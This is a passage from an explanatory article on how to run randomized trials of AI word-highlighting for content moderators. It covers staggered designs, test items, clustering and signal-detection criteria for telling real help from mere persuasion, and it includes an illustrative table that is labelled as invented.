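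Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of such errors in simple models. In one, people agree with the algorithm more as they get used to it, by up to β. If they have its help on only a share *p* of items, they develop only a share *p* of this habit, so even a long trial would underestimate the rise in agreement by (1 − *p*)β. Suppose getting used to permanent highlights would eventually raise moderators' agreement with the detector by ten percentage points. A trial with highlights on half the flags would miss five of those points. On false flags, where agreeing with the detector is a mistake, the trial would underestimate moderators' error rate by five points, which is as large as the effect the main trial is meant to detect.

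Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" instead, in which some people always have the help, some never do, and others gain or lose it on staggered dates. A simplified version for moderation would have four groups and one change after three months. The results in the table are invented.

| Months 1–3 | Month 4 | False flags upheld in month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | No highlights | 30% |
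| No highlights | Highlights | 25% |
| Highlights | Highlights | 33% |
| Highlights | No highlights | 36% |

New highlights reduce wrongly upheld flags by five points (25% against 30%). But long use adds eight points (33% against 25%), so moderators who always had highlights do worse than those who never had them. A company that tested highlights for only a month might have adopted them. The last group's rate of upholding false flags is six points higher than that of people who never saw highlights, which would be evidence of lost skill. Random assignment would keep differences between the groups from confusing this comparison, as changes in patients and workload do in the Polish colonoscopy results.

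The staggered design needs many people. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, where habit raised agreement by up to ten points, it needed more than about 833 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. A smaller company could randomly assign each moderator to see highlights either always or never. That uses people more efficiently, but it can't separate the immediate effect of highlights from the effect of habit.

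Nobody knows the right answers in a live queue in advance, so the company can mix in test items that the panel has already judged and that affect no real account. Two falsely flagged test items a day would give each moderator 40 in four working weeks. Moderators should know that the queue contains tests, but not which items are tests. The panel should also check a random sample of real decisions, in case moderators learn to recognise the test items. The company should not use random highlights in a live queue, because they could contribute to a wrongful ban.

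Researchers can run such a trial during people's normal work. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) used a browser extension to show AI-drafted feedback to teaching assistants as they graded homework throughout a semester. However, it included only 11 assistants, far too few for the comparisons proposed here.

Moderators who share an office may also tell each other which highlights to ignore. Assigning everyone in an office to the same screen would keep this advice from passing between study groups within the office, but it would make the estimates much less precise. If ten moderators in an office judged a total of 400 false flags, a correlation of only 0.01 within the office would alone produce a design effect of 4.99.

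### Telling help from persuasion

Before the trial, the researchers should write down what each pattern of results would mean. The table compares real highlights with the flag alone. A lower c means moderators lean more towards upholding flags.

| Pattern | False flags upheld | Violations cleared | d' | c | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Fewer | No more | Higher | Little change | Shorter or not much longer |
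| Persuasion | More | Fewer | Little change | Lower | Often shorter |
| Speed only | No more | No more | Little change | Little change | Shorter |
| Greater caution | Fewer | More | Little change | Higher | Any |

Persuading moderators to uphold more flags could still reduce the total cost in a queue where most flags are correct. But the company could get the same benefit by telling them to do so, without paying for highlights.

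The group with random highlights can show whether colour alone persuades moderators. Real highlights are justified only if moderators decide correctly more often with them than with random highlights, and more often than with the flag alone.

*Study design* explains that failing to find a difference between two treatments does not establish that they are equivalent, so a non-significant difference is not enough to claim that highlights save time "without loss of accuracy." The researchers have to set the largest increase in mistakes they would tolerate and show that the true increase is probably smaller. Under the earlier assumptions, ruling out a five-point rise in false flags upheld would take about 97 moderators per group, and ruling out a two-point rise would take about 608. A company may therefore have to accept some uncertainty about small harms.

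*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people followed correct AI advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, a significant increase. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant change. The effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.387), so the researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. The moderation trial should test for this difference too, because persuasion alone could produce a significant result on correct flags and a non-significant one on false flags.

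The most awkward result would be that highlights improve decisions when they cover the decisive words and worsen decisions when they don't. The company couldn't turn off only the bad highlights, because the software can't identify which words a panel would underline. The company could look for warning signs, such as scores spread thinly over a long text, and show those items without colour. It would then have to test that version too, since moderators might start to treat flags without colour as weak.
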